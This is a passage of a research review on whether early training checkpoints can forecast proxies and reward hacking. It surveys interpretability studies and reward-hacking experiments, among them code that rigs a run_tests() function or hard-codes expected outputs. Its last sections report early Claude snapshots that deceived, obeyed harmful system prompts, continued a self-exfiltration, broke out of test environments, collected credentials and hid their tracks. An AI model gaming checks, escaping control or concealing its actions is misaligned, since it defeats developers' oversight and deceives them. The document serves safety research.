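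The score jumped as the loss fell steeply, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Shortly afterwards, accuracy rose abruptly on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a slightly different ungrammatical one. A researcher could therefore have used the attention pattern to predict this ability shortly before it appeared, but only if they had thought to measure grammar.

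Across seeds, however, models with a higher pattern score were not better at language, so observing the pattern could not show that grammar depended on it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended strongly to grammatical neighbours. They kept the penalty throughout some runs, removed it early in others, and rewarded the pattern instead in a further set. The table gives results at step 100,000. The second column is the geometric mean probability the model gave to the hidden token, calculated from the loss.

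| Grammar pattern | Loss | Probability of the hidden token | BLiMP | GLUE (language tasks after fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 17.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 17.4% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 13.3% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 9.2% | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the abrupt rise in grammatical ability. This is much better evidence that the ability depends on the pattern than their timing alone. Suppressing the pattern for only 3,000 steps slightly lowered the loss. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between the pattern and another strategy, which appeared near step 6,000 when the pattern was suppressed. They suggest that a short delay lets the model learn some of the other strategy before the grammar pattern takes over.

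The benefit is small and may partly reflect selection, since the team chose 3,000 steps from several release times because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Longer suppression had a larger, harmful effect. When the penalty lasted well beyond step 6,000, the jump in the grammar pattern never occurred, and lifting the penalty while the rival strategy was forming produced the worst models on every measure. The model needed the grammar pattern, so the pattern isn't a shortcut in the usual sense, but the effects of suppressing it early evidently differed greatly depending on whether the suppression ended before or after another strategy had formed.

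### Complexity tracked through training

Chen and colleagues had to choose a skill to measure, and they chose grammar. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find stages without choosing a skill. They applied the local learning coefficient, the complexity measure from the cheese grid, to a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights trained on ordinary text.

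They estimated it at successive checkpoints from how much small changes to the weights raised the loss. They then smoothed the resulting curve and marked the points where it briefly went flat as boundaries between stages. They looked for what the model had learned in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
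| 900–6,500 | It learned common three- and four-token phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads began attending to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began learning from its prompt |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

Training with other seeds produced similar stages. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect in the second stage, before outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. The team knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

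A second transformer, which learned to do regression from examples in its prompt, was closer to the case a developer would face. It had learned to use the examples by step 40,000. From then until step 126,000, its error on typical prompts kept falling, but it got worse at prompts with unusually large inputs. A test on typical prompts would have shown only improvement. The coefficient fell markedly over the same steps, which was a reason to look further, but it didn't show that large inputs were the problem.

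The coefficient can therefore show that a network is changing, but it can't identify a proxy or measure reliance on one. Hoogland and colleagues say that someone still has to interpret each change, and they expect the coefficient to reveal only large-scale developments. A flat point in the curve is also hard to recognise until training has continued past it. The theory strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained network has not reached, although the estimates were stable in practice.

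### Three geometric phases

A simpler measurement gave another set of stages in much larger models. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, recorded the last-layer activity of OLMo and Pythia checkpoints on 15,000 passages of text. They split the variation in this activity among perpendicular directions and calculated its *effective rank*,

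exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

The loss fell almost steadily in these models, but the effective rank dropped sharply while the learning rate was still increasing, then grew two- or threefold, then shrank again as the variation concentrated in fewer directions. During the growth phase, Pythia's predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely, and the match was closest late in the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the final contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose during both the growth and the contraction.

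Phrase frequency is a plausible proxy for understanding a question, since the two often favour the same next word. A test near the end of the growth phase might therefore exaggerate the finished model's dependence on familiar phrases. But Li and colleagues measured agreement with phrase statistics, not reliance on them, and rank alone doesn't identify any feature. The contraction may not be the last phase, because the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in its run.

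### One dictionary for many checkpoints

To name a feature, researchers must separate it from the rest of the network's activity. The activity at a given layer is a list of numbers, 768 of them in Pythia-160M (the version with 160 million weights). A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rebuilds this list by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are its features, and ideally each one responds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. However, autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce dictionaries whose entries don't correspond.

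A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one set of features for many checkpoints. Ge and colleagues ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. The crosscoder combined the activity from all 32 into one list of feature strengths, where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i at position x in the text. It then rebuilt each checkpoint's activity separately:

activity at checkpoint θ ≈ b_θ + Σ fᵢ(x) · d_{i,θ}.

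Here d_{i,θ} is the direction of feature i at that checkpoint, and b_θ is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activity and the use of features, the latter in proportion to their strength and the length of d_{i,θ}. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, any length in its direction only adds to the penalties, so the length shrinks almost to zero. Ge and colleagues could therefore use the length to see when a feature was present, and the angle between its directions at two checkpoints to see how far the direction had turned. As a check, they trained probes to detect the same features, and the probes made fewer errors where the directions were longer (correlation −0.867).

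Someone names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. The team estimated a feature's effect on an output by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output score with respect to that activation, then tested the highest-ranked features by removing them.

One task was in effect a conflict test. In "The teachers near the desk are", the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular, so a model that uses the nearest noun as a proxy for the subject would choose the wrong verb. In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" appeared later. The features that most influenced the answer changed during training. Removing a few dozen features could disrupt the model's answers, and keeping only those could largely restore them. On a harder task, working out which person in a sentence receives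 an object, the top features were necessary but not sufficient.

The crosscoder comes closest of the methods described here to naming a proxy and measuring how much the model relies on it, but its dictionary was trained on data that included the final checkpoint. A developer partway through a run would have to build a dictionary from the checkpoints saved so far, without knowing whether it included the features that would matter later.

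### Which early features last

The features present at the random starting weights mostly faded during training. New ones began to form near step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through a Pythia run. At about the same time, most features turned so far that their old and new directions were almost perpendicular. They turned more slowly after that, and their final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000. A developer who located a proxy's direction at step 500 would therefore probably have to find it again at step 2,000, even if the model still represented the same proxy.

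Ge and colleagues report that most of the new features were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Of the 32 checkpoints, 20 came from before step 10,000, and 11 of those from before step 1,000. A feature that first appears at step 1,000 can therefore be present in at most 21 checkpoints, or 66%, so one that passes 60% has lasted almost to the end of the run. Two other seeds of Pythia-160M and a GPT-2 model showed the same division near step 1,000.

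Simpler features tended to come first, and *Sparse features through time* reports the same for the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The tendency is weak, though. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the time each feature peaked, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Some apparent disappearances come from the crosscoder itself. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to repeated text and existed one after another without overlapping. Larger dictionaries split this concept into even more successive features, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of them. Someone who tracked only the first feature would conclude that the model had lost the concept, when it had probably refined it. A proxy could seem to vanish in the same way, so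 a developer should also look for new features that respond to similar text.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) suggest that a feature's chance of survival depends heavily on how broadly it responds across the text. They trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, then matched features that responded to the same tokens. They ranked the features present at step 1,000 by breadth. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

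These survival rates are probably too low, especially for narrow features. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching features between separately trained autoencoders is error-prone, because autoencoders with different seeds learn partly different features. A feature without a match could therefore still be in the model but missed by the second autoencoder. This may explain much of the difference from Ge and colleagues' results, in which features appeared more stable.

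Stecher and colleagues also asked which lasting features mattered. They identified about 50 features in each model that were stable across at least four of the six later checkpoints, and called them persistent carriers. Removing the 51 carriers from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90, which cut the typical probability of the correct next token to 41% of its previous value. Removing 49 similarly broad but less persistent features raised the loss by 0.57, though the margins of error for the two results overlapped. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where removing the carriers raised the loss by 0.52 and removing the less persistent features raised it by 0.14.

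A predictor that used only how features responded at step 1,000 identified future carriers fairly well. Given one future carrier and one other feature, it ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time in the smaller model and 83% in the larger. The carriers' directions were still far from final. Putting the step-1,000 directions back into the finished Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the carriers. An early checkpoint could therefore show what a lasting feature responds to long before it showed the feature's eventual effect on the output. Many of the most important carriers had routine functions, such as marking boundaries between bytes of text, so lasting and influential features need not be proxies.

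### Features that matter at different times

A feature can stay in a network while its effect on the output changes. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured this by estimating, at each of three checkpoints, how much the model's preference for a correct verb would change if a feature were set to zero. They then divided each effect by the sum of the three. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

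A Pythia model with a billion parameters went from about 50% to over 90% accuracy on subject–verb agreement in the first 4 billion tokens of training, or roughly 2,000 steps. The table shows how the importance of four features was divided among three checkpoints.

| What the feature responds to | About step 500 | About step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
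| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for grammatical categories generally replaced features for particular word pieces, but the feature for "man" almost stopped mattering and then mattered again. New features also kept gaining importance after accuracy had levelled off. The score on a conflict test could therefore stop changing while the features behind the answers continue to change, and those features might behave differently on inputs the test doesn't include.

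This measure is better evidence of reliance than the mere presence of a feature. However, it is a gradient-based approximation, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee a causal effect. They also found early checkpoints the hardest to interpret, which makes it difficult to identify a proxy from them.

### Information that has not reached the output

A conflict test on a very early checkpoint can fail because the model's *readout* is still forming, a reason unrelated to proxies. The readout is the last step in a language model, a table of weights that converts the final internal activity into a score for every possible next token. He et al. showed that it is still forming at the point in training when researchers say many early abilities emerge. In Pythia, it reorganised mainly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or about steps 500 to 1,600.

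Researchers gave the billion-weight Pythia the words "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are". It could have been matching the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", or simply favouring a common word. When the researchers kept the activity from step 1,000 but replaced the readout with the final one, "are" became more likely than "is".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activity is (1, 2), and the readout weights for "are" minus those for "is" are (0.5, −0.4). The score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the model predicts "is". If the weights later become (0.5, 0.6), the same activity gives 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, and the model predicts "are".

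At step 1,000, the model's output did not yet follow the subject, but probes on its activity would have found which noun was the subject. A developer who tested only the output could have wrongly concluded that the model had not learned this. Like the image classifiers whose last layer researchers retrained, the network had encoded the right feature but was not yet using it properly.

The timing also depends on the learning rate of the readout. He et al. trained small models that differed only in this rate. A higher rate closed the gap between encoding and output sooner and had little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If a pilot run and a main run use different readout learning rates, an ability or a proxy could appear in their outputs at different steps even if both networks encode it at the same time.

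### How an example's influence changes

The same training example can help a model at one stage and hinder it at another. To measure this, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, sampled slightly altered copies of the network around successive checkpoints and recorded every example's loss in every copy. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one should reduce the loss on the other, and if they tend to move in opposite directions, it should increase it.

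They tested the method on a deep linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants, much like the one Saxe and colleagues analysed. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, then hurt while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. Leaving out an example for a short period had the greatest effect when that example's measured influence peaked.

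The theory suggests a way to find conflict examples without guessing the proxy. Suppose an idealised learner is moving from one solution to another and has a share π of its belief in the new one. The move adds a term to the covariance between the losses on examples i and j:

π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ,

where Δ is the difference between an example's expected loss under the old solution and under the new one. If two conflict examples each have a loss of 3 under the proxy and 1 under the intended rule, the term is 0.04 when π is 1%, 0.36 when it is 10%, and 1 when it is 50%. For an ordinary example that both rules handle equally well, it is always zero. The largest spikes should therefore pick out the examples on which the two solutions disagree most. A developer could read those examples and perhaps recognise the proxy.

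Lee and colleagues tested the method on semantic categories and types of token, not on shortcuts. In Pythia, they averaged the influence within predefined classes, such as opening brackets and repeated patterns. The influence of repeated patterns on one another began to rise near step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. Ge and colleagues found that most induction features in their largest Pythia model appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so when an ability seems to emerge can depend greatly on how it is measured.

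The method can suggest which data drive a change and when, but it does not identify the feature the model learned or show how much the output relies on it. It may be most useful for timing corrections. In a small language model, the induction circuit formed much faster when repeated patterns were given extra weight as it began to form than when they were given extra weight earlier. If the same is true of proxies, adding counterexamples might work best at a particular stage of training.

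### Objections to the approach

The 2023 proposal listed several ways it might fail. Phase changes might account for too little of a network's structure, or happen too often for researchers to sort out. A single change might involve most of the network, or the structures might form separately without yielding an understanding of the whole. In response to the concern about the size of changes, the proposal cited evidence that networks can perform very well even when training can change them in only a few directions. The later results are mixed. Ge and colleagues found that some features appeared abruptly and others formed gradually, and the turn near step 1,000 affected most of the features in a layer at once.

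In a comment on the proposal, John Wentworth argued that it understated how much phase changes matter for safety. He wrote that behaviour changes slowly enough between phase changes for observers to see where it is heading, but that extrapolation fails during them. His argument is persuasive for behaviour that somebody is measuring. However, the regression transformer lost its ability to handle large inputs over tens of thousands of steps, and a developer who tested only typical prompts would have had no trend to extrapolate.

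Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the proposal and called it one of the most interesting research programmes in AI alignment, but she pointed to the gap between ideal Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues later acknowledged this gap too. Hoogland and colleagues had already conceded that the relationship was unclear, but they argued that the two should be connected because the shape of the loss around a network's weights governs both. Two years later, Lee and colleagues still described this gap as the main theoretical one.

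Mikhail Samin raised the most important objection for forecasting when he asked whether researchers could see the conditions for a phase change before it happened. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that the complexity measure seemed to respond earlier than training or test performance, but that he didn't know whether it responded early enough to catch a structure as it began to form. The 2026 work by Stecher and colleagues gives a partial answer, because their predictor identified many lasting features at step 1,000. But it could rank only features that already existed, so it missed the 14 of 51 persistent carriers in the smaller model and 20 of 49 in the larger one that appeared later.

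## Language models that learn to exploit their reward

An early checkpoint can lack behaviours as well as features that appear later in training. When a model is trained with a reward, the strategy that eventually earns the most reward may hardly occur at first. In *reward hacking*, a model exploits a flaw in its reward to score highly without doing the intended task. For example, a model learning to program may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

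*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied two such flaws using LeetCode programming exercises. In one version, the instructions mention that a function called run_tests() will check the program, but they don't show the function. The model can write its own run_tests() that accepts anything, and the flawed check then runs that function. In the other version, the flawed check uses only the examples printed in the instructions, so the model can copy out the expected answers. One such program, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for all others.

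A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the full set of tests or the flawed check. A hack therefore earned as much as a real solution and much more than an honest attempt that failed. In the cheese grid, lost reward pushed the mouse away from the proxy, but here it pushes the model towards the proxy because honest attempts lose reward when they fail. An early checkpoint is therefore likely to look better than the finished model.

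### When hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs and more than 19 million sampled answers. The runs followed 33 *recipes*, each a combination of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. The researchers defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. An answer with a rigged run_tests() counted as a hack even if the program also solved the problem. A program that copied the printed examples counted only if it passed all of them and failed every other test.

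A higher hacking rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. In one comparison, the starting model that hacked more took longer to reach the halfway mark. The same starting model also hacked at very different times under different training recipes.

The training method helps to explain why. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. An answer with reward q gets the signal

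(q − μ)/σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Answers with a positive signal become more likely. Suppose 16 programs all compile, one of them is a hack and the other 15 fail. The hack's signal is 3.87. If eight of those 15 had solved the problem, the hack's signal would be only 0.88, because it would no longer stand out. Hacks therefore gain most on problems that the model can't yet solve.

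Deng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why training on easy problems before hard ones, as developers often do, led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. This order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

Sampling more answers per problem could also make hacking start earlier, because a rare hack is more likely to appear and be reinforced. If 0.5% of the answers to a problem are hacks, a group of 16 has an 8% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance.

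### Simulating a run that nobody has made

SimHack forecasts the onset for a new recipe by simulating the model's behaviour without its weights. It works as follows:

1. Sample many answers from the starting model and record, for each problem, what share are correct, hacks or neither.
2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next training step and draw imaginary answers to each at random, using those shares.
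3. Give each imaginary answer the signal it would get in GRPO.
4. Use the signals to adjust the shares for every problem, including problems outside the batch.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the run ends, and note when half the answers are hacks.
6. Repeat the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onsets.

The adjustment in step 4 is the part that SimHack has to learn. Let p be the starting share of each behaviour on a problem. The later shares are proportional to

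p_correct · e^(Δ_correct), p_hack · e^(Δ_hack) and p_other,

where both Δs start at zero. Leaving out some smoothing over time, each step changes them by

ρ(AΔ + b),

where ρ follows the recipe's learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the changes made so far, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the signals in the batch and on learned numbers for how strongly a behaviour on one problem affects behaviour on the others. Deng and colleagues chose these numbers to fit the behaviour recorded at every step of some real reference runs.

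The next table follows an invented problem on which hacks start out rare but gain faster than correct answers.

| Δ_correct | Δ_hack | Correct | Hacks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 2 | 6 | 13% | 71% | 16% |

A developer examining the middle row's checkpoint would see that correct answers had doubled and still outnumbered hacks. By the last row, the share of correct answers has fallen, even though training kept reinforcing them.

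### How good the forecasts were

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-weight model and trained that model ten times on each recipe. The forecasts of the median onset were wrong by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the median of the other five, and this estimate was wrong by 23.5%.

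The simulation beat real runs of the right model even though it was based on a much smaller one. This is probably mainly because onset varies so much between runs that five are too few to locate the median precisely, while the simulator can average over a hundred. With easy problems first, though, five real runs did slightly better (8.8% error against 9.5%). For one recipe with a low learning rate, both errors were zero, most likely because the runs never reached onset and the team counted the last step as onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulation and 26.9% for the real runs.

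A cautious developer may care more about the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack than about the median. In forecasting that step, SimHack scored 7.9% and the five real runs scored 8.3%, where lower is better, so the two were nearly the same.

The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, and a single run of the larger model took about 49. The simulator therefore saves compute once it replaces about three runs of the larger model, not counting the compute needed to sample the starting model about a thousand times per problem. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four problem orders that looked safer. In real training, hacking became dominant an average of 96.6% later with these orders than with four ordinary ones. This delay helps only if the run ends, or someone repairs the reward, before hacking takes over.

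SimHack forecasts a run without using any of its checkpoints, because Deng and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to what is available before training. A developer could presumably restart the simulation partway through a run, using answers sampled from an early checkpoint. SimHack also can't discover a hack, because someone has to know the hack and be able to detect it to label the answers. Its forecasts assume that the new run draws on the same pool of problems as the reference runs.

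Detectors that don't depend on a named hack might relax one of these requirements. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model had committed to an answer after each step of its written reasoning. Models that used a shortcut tended to commit near the beginning. The method ranked a shortcut answer above an honest one 87% of the time when the hidden clue was a question index number equal to the answer, and 77% of the time on programming questions with a different clue. But the team tested models that had already trained long enough to benefit from the clue, which is a much easier case than an early checkpoint with a few scattered hacks.

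### Judges with planted preferences

Tests can't check an essay or medical advice, so developers often have another language model score such answers against a written list of criteria, or *rubric*. The judge's preferences then become part of the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted preferences so they could tell when the hacking began. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, and also recorded the score without the bonus.

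The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times, planting one of four preferences in one of two tasks each time. Reward hacking took over in six of the runs. They dated its onset to the step at which the bonus for the preferred feature was noticeably raising the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds for these conditions and used the step that came up most often.

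The team attributes the differences in timing to how the feature relates to good work early in training. They measured this relationship with an *odds ratio* calculated from the first 60 steps. Suppose 10 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, compared with 17 of 100 unsuccessful ones. The odds are 10/90 and 17/83, and dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean the feature had no connection with success.

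| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (range across thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
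| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |

Wang and colleagues argue that training reinforces whatever successful answers contain, so a feature that often accompanies success spreads with it, while one that accompanies failure can spread only through its bonus. The rank correlation of −0.83 between odds ratio and onset supports this, but it comes from only six runs and the fit is loose. Runs with ratios of 0.86 and 0.91 had onsets 210 steps apart. In the two runs without hacking, the team suspects that the model produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

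Unlike SimHack, this method uses evidence from the run itself, but that evidence is easy to misread. At step 60, self-praise was associated with worse answers, and a developer could easily have assumed that training would remove it. It eventually became dominant in both tasks. On the health task, it lowered the model's benchmark score from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without a planted preference raised the score to 47.4. A weak early link with success predicted that the proxy would emerge late, but did not rule it out.

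Once hacking began, it also spread at different speeds depending on the feature. The set format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected this. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to use each feature, it produced the set format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A proxy that is hard to produce can therefore give a developer more time between the first signs of hacking and full reliance on the proxy.

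The team also built a software agent to find the onset from training logs, without access to the planted preference. Its better version was within 16 steps of the onset in five runs. In the format run it was off by 82 steps, but still inside the range. Simpler monitors that judged the reasoning at each step separately missed three of the six cases. The agent compared early answers with late ones, because a flattering or oddly formatted answer may seem unremarkable alone. This makes it good for dating a change afterwards, but a developer at step 60 doesn't have late answers to compare yet.

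### Looking for hacks that hardly ever happen

A checkpoint from the middle of a run can also be misleading. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes three phases in training by reward: models tried to hack and failed, went back to solving the problems legitimately, and later returned to hacking. A checkpoint from the second phase would suggest that the model had stopped trying to hack. The study used models from late 2024, before this type of reward training became routine, so that earlier training couldn't hide the pattern. Newer models may not go through the same phases.

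EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* presents a way to estimate how likely a checkpoint is to hack when hacks are too rare to count. The group, which researches open models, trained a copy of the model to hack and collected the opening words of its reasoning. They had the checkpoint continue from those words, then corrected for how unlikely it was to have written them itself. For instance, if the copy writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the checkpoint would write it once in a million, each resulting hack counts as 1/10,000 of a hack.

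At the earliest checkpoint, the method's estimate of the hacking rate was far too low, at 3 in a billion compared with about 3 in 10,000 from direct sampling. The trend in the estimates was more useful for predicting which types of hack would later exceed 10% of answers. With the shortest series of checkpoints, the slope ranked a type that crossed this threshold above one that didn't in 90% of comparisons. With a slightly longer series, it did so in all of them.

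This is the most direct attempt here to forecast reward hacking from early checkpoints, but EleutherAI acknowledges that the task was easy. The model learned from examples of hacks instead of from a reward. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that had never been trained on hacks, so the method mostly had to distinguish those models from the one trained on hacks.

The early hacks also seemed to come from ordinary attempts that happened to exploit the flaw, while later ones looked deliberate. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. A developer who reads an early checkpoint's reasoning could therefore find nothing suspicious, even when it leads to a successful hack.

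How early a checkpoint can predict the final behavior depends on the training. When Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, most of the change in their hacking rate came within the first 64 steps, so a checkpoint saved just after that would have shown most of the final effect. The choice of model also matters. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers had trouble producing hacking through reward training at all, and suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. Deng and colleagues saw Qwen 3 models hack readily, perhaps because one exploit worked on all their problems. A pilot run that shows no hacking in one model family is therefore weak evidence about a main run with another.

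### Optimizing the prompt instead of the weights

These forecasts all begin with a hack that someone has already identified. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, looked for hacks by changing a model's instructions rather than its weights. One model attempts the tasks, and a stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the first model's instructions. If the new instructions lead to higher reward on the same tasks, they join a pool of candidates for further rewriting. Since the instructions are in English, a developer can read what the process has learned.

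The experiments used three flawed rewards. In a multiple-choice quiz, half of the questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and the model had to follow the hint to get the reward. In a set of conversations about delusional ideas, the model got more reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI and for answering sceptical users sensibly. In a word puzzle, the model had to list possible flaws in its own solution, but the grader also read the list, so admitting flaws lowered its reward.

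Instructions that produced frequent hacking usually described the hack openly. Models that learned the same hacks through reward training mentioned them less consistently in their reasoning, because the hacks are simple enough to carry out without reasoning. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the instructions that led to hacking, hacking fell and performance on the intended task rose.

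The method saves compute when used in place of a pilot run, since reward training needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. But the search may miss exploits that a full run would find, because in two of the three settings no set of instructions scored as high as reward training did. The stronger models tended not to propose hacks until the researchers explicitly asked for them. If the starting model already misbehaves, the optimized prompts may not mention the misbehavior, because the model does it without being told. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised its own work whatever the instructions, and the optimized prompts did not mention self-criticism. The method remains untested on elaborate exploits in code, and a few prompts encouraged hacking only indirectly.

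An optimized prompt can show which proxies a reward favours, but not which of them a model will learn through weight training, or when. It is probably most useful for suggesting a proxy to look for. If the prompt tells the model to agree with trusting users, for example, a developer can write a conflict test for that behaviour or build the detector that a simulator such as SimHack needs. Finding no hack in the prompt is much weaker evidence about what the model will learn than finding one.

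### Early snapshots and released models

Developers of the largest models sometimes publish findings from checkpoints, which they call snapshots. The May 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' safety tests, compares early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. The card covers much more than reward hacking, but the question is still whether early checkpoints predict the final model's behavior.

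Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed most of this deception to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful *system prompts*, the standing instructions a business gives a model. Obedience is a workable proxy for good behaviour when the instructions are decent, but a harmful system prompt is a conflict test because obeying it means behaving badly. In one set of these tests, which included a medical app that pushed sham products, early snapshots complied nearly every time.

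Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes, because it doubted that the omission was the only cause. The released model very rarely complied.

| Behaviour | Early snapshots | Released model | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying harmful system prompts | Nearly always, in one set of tests | Very rarely | Anthropic restored the missing data and made other changes |
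| Giving harmful advice when a user supplies the start of the answer | Serious weakness | Slightly worse than earlier models | Targeted repair |
| Inventing details from published research on deceptive AI | Sometimes | Largely gone | Targeted repair |
| Continuing an escape from Anthropic's servers that seems to be under way | Present | Largely still present | Targeted repair only very late |
| Claiming odd or malicious goals | Common | Occasional odd goals, mostly harmless ones | Further training made the model more coherent |

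In the first three rows, the developers saw a problem and changed the planned training to remove it. The difference between snapshot and release is therefore not evidence that the early warning was false, or that ordinary training would have corrected the behaviour. An early checkpoint supports a forecast of what will happen if the run continues as planned.

The escape tests come closer to showing what happens without a repair. The model was told that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, and it usually continued. Anthropic found that its ordinary training hardly penalised this behaviour, which largely persisted until release, as early preferences did in Brown and Young's maze agents.

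The change in stated goals looks more like an effect of further training. Early snapshots stated goals ranging from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation. Anthropic describes these snapshots as generally incoherent, so the statements are probably weak evidence of any stable goal. This case is also ambiguous, because some of the goals seemed to come from the published research that Anthropic later trained the model to disregard.

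A developer could separate the two causes by training two copies of a snapshot, one on the original plan and one on the repaired plan, and giving both the same tests. Even the simpler comparison was incomplete for Claude 4, because Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the released model. It inferred from similar scenarios that the model behaved about as well as other models in use. The LessWrong post *notes on claude 4 system card* argues that a second outside assessment would have been nearly as valuable as the first, since obedience to system prompts may have hidden subtler problems. That seems right, because the remaining problems are easiest to see once a repair has removed the most obvious cause.

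*Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier versions of the model broke out of test environments, collected passwords and other credentials, and covered up what they had done. The final model did so much less. *Section 4a* of the same summary says that all of the most severe incidents came before the final version. A developer who relied on the early versions would have overestimated how often the release misbehaved, but would have known which kinds of misbehavior to test for.

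### When the model recognises the test

Comparisons like these assume that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. If a later checkpoint recognises tests more often, its results may improve while its behaviour in real use stays the same.

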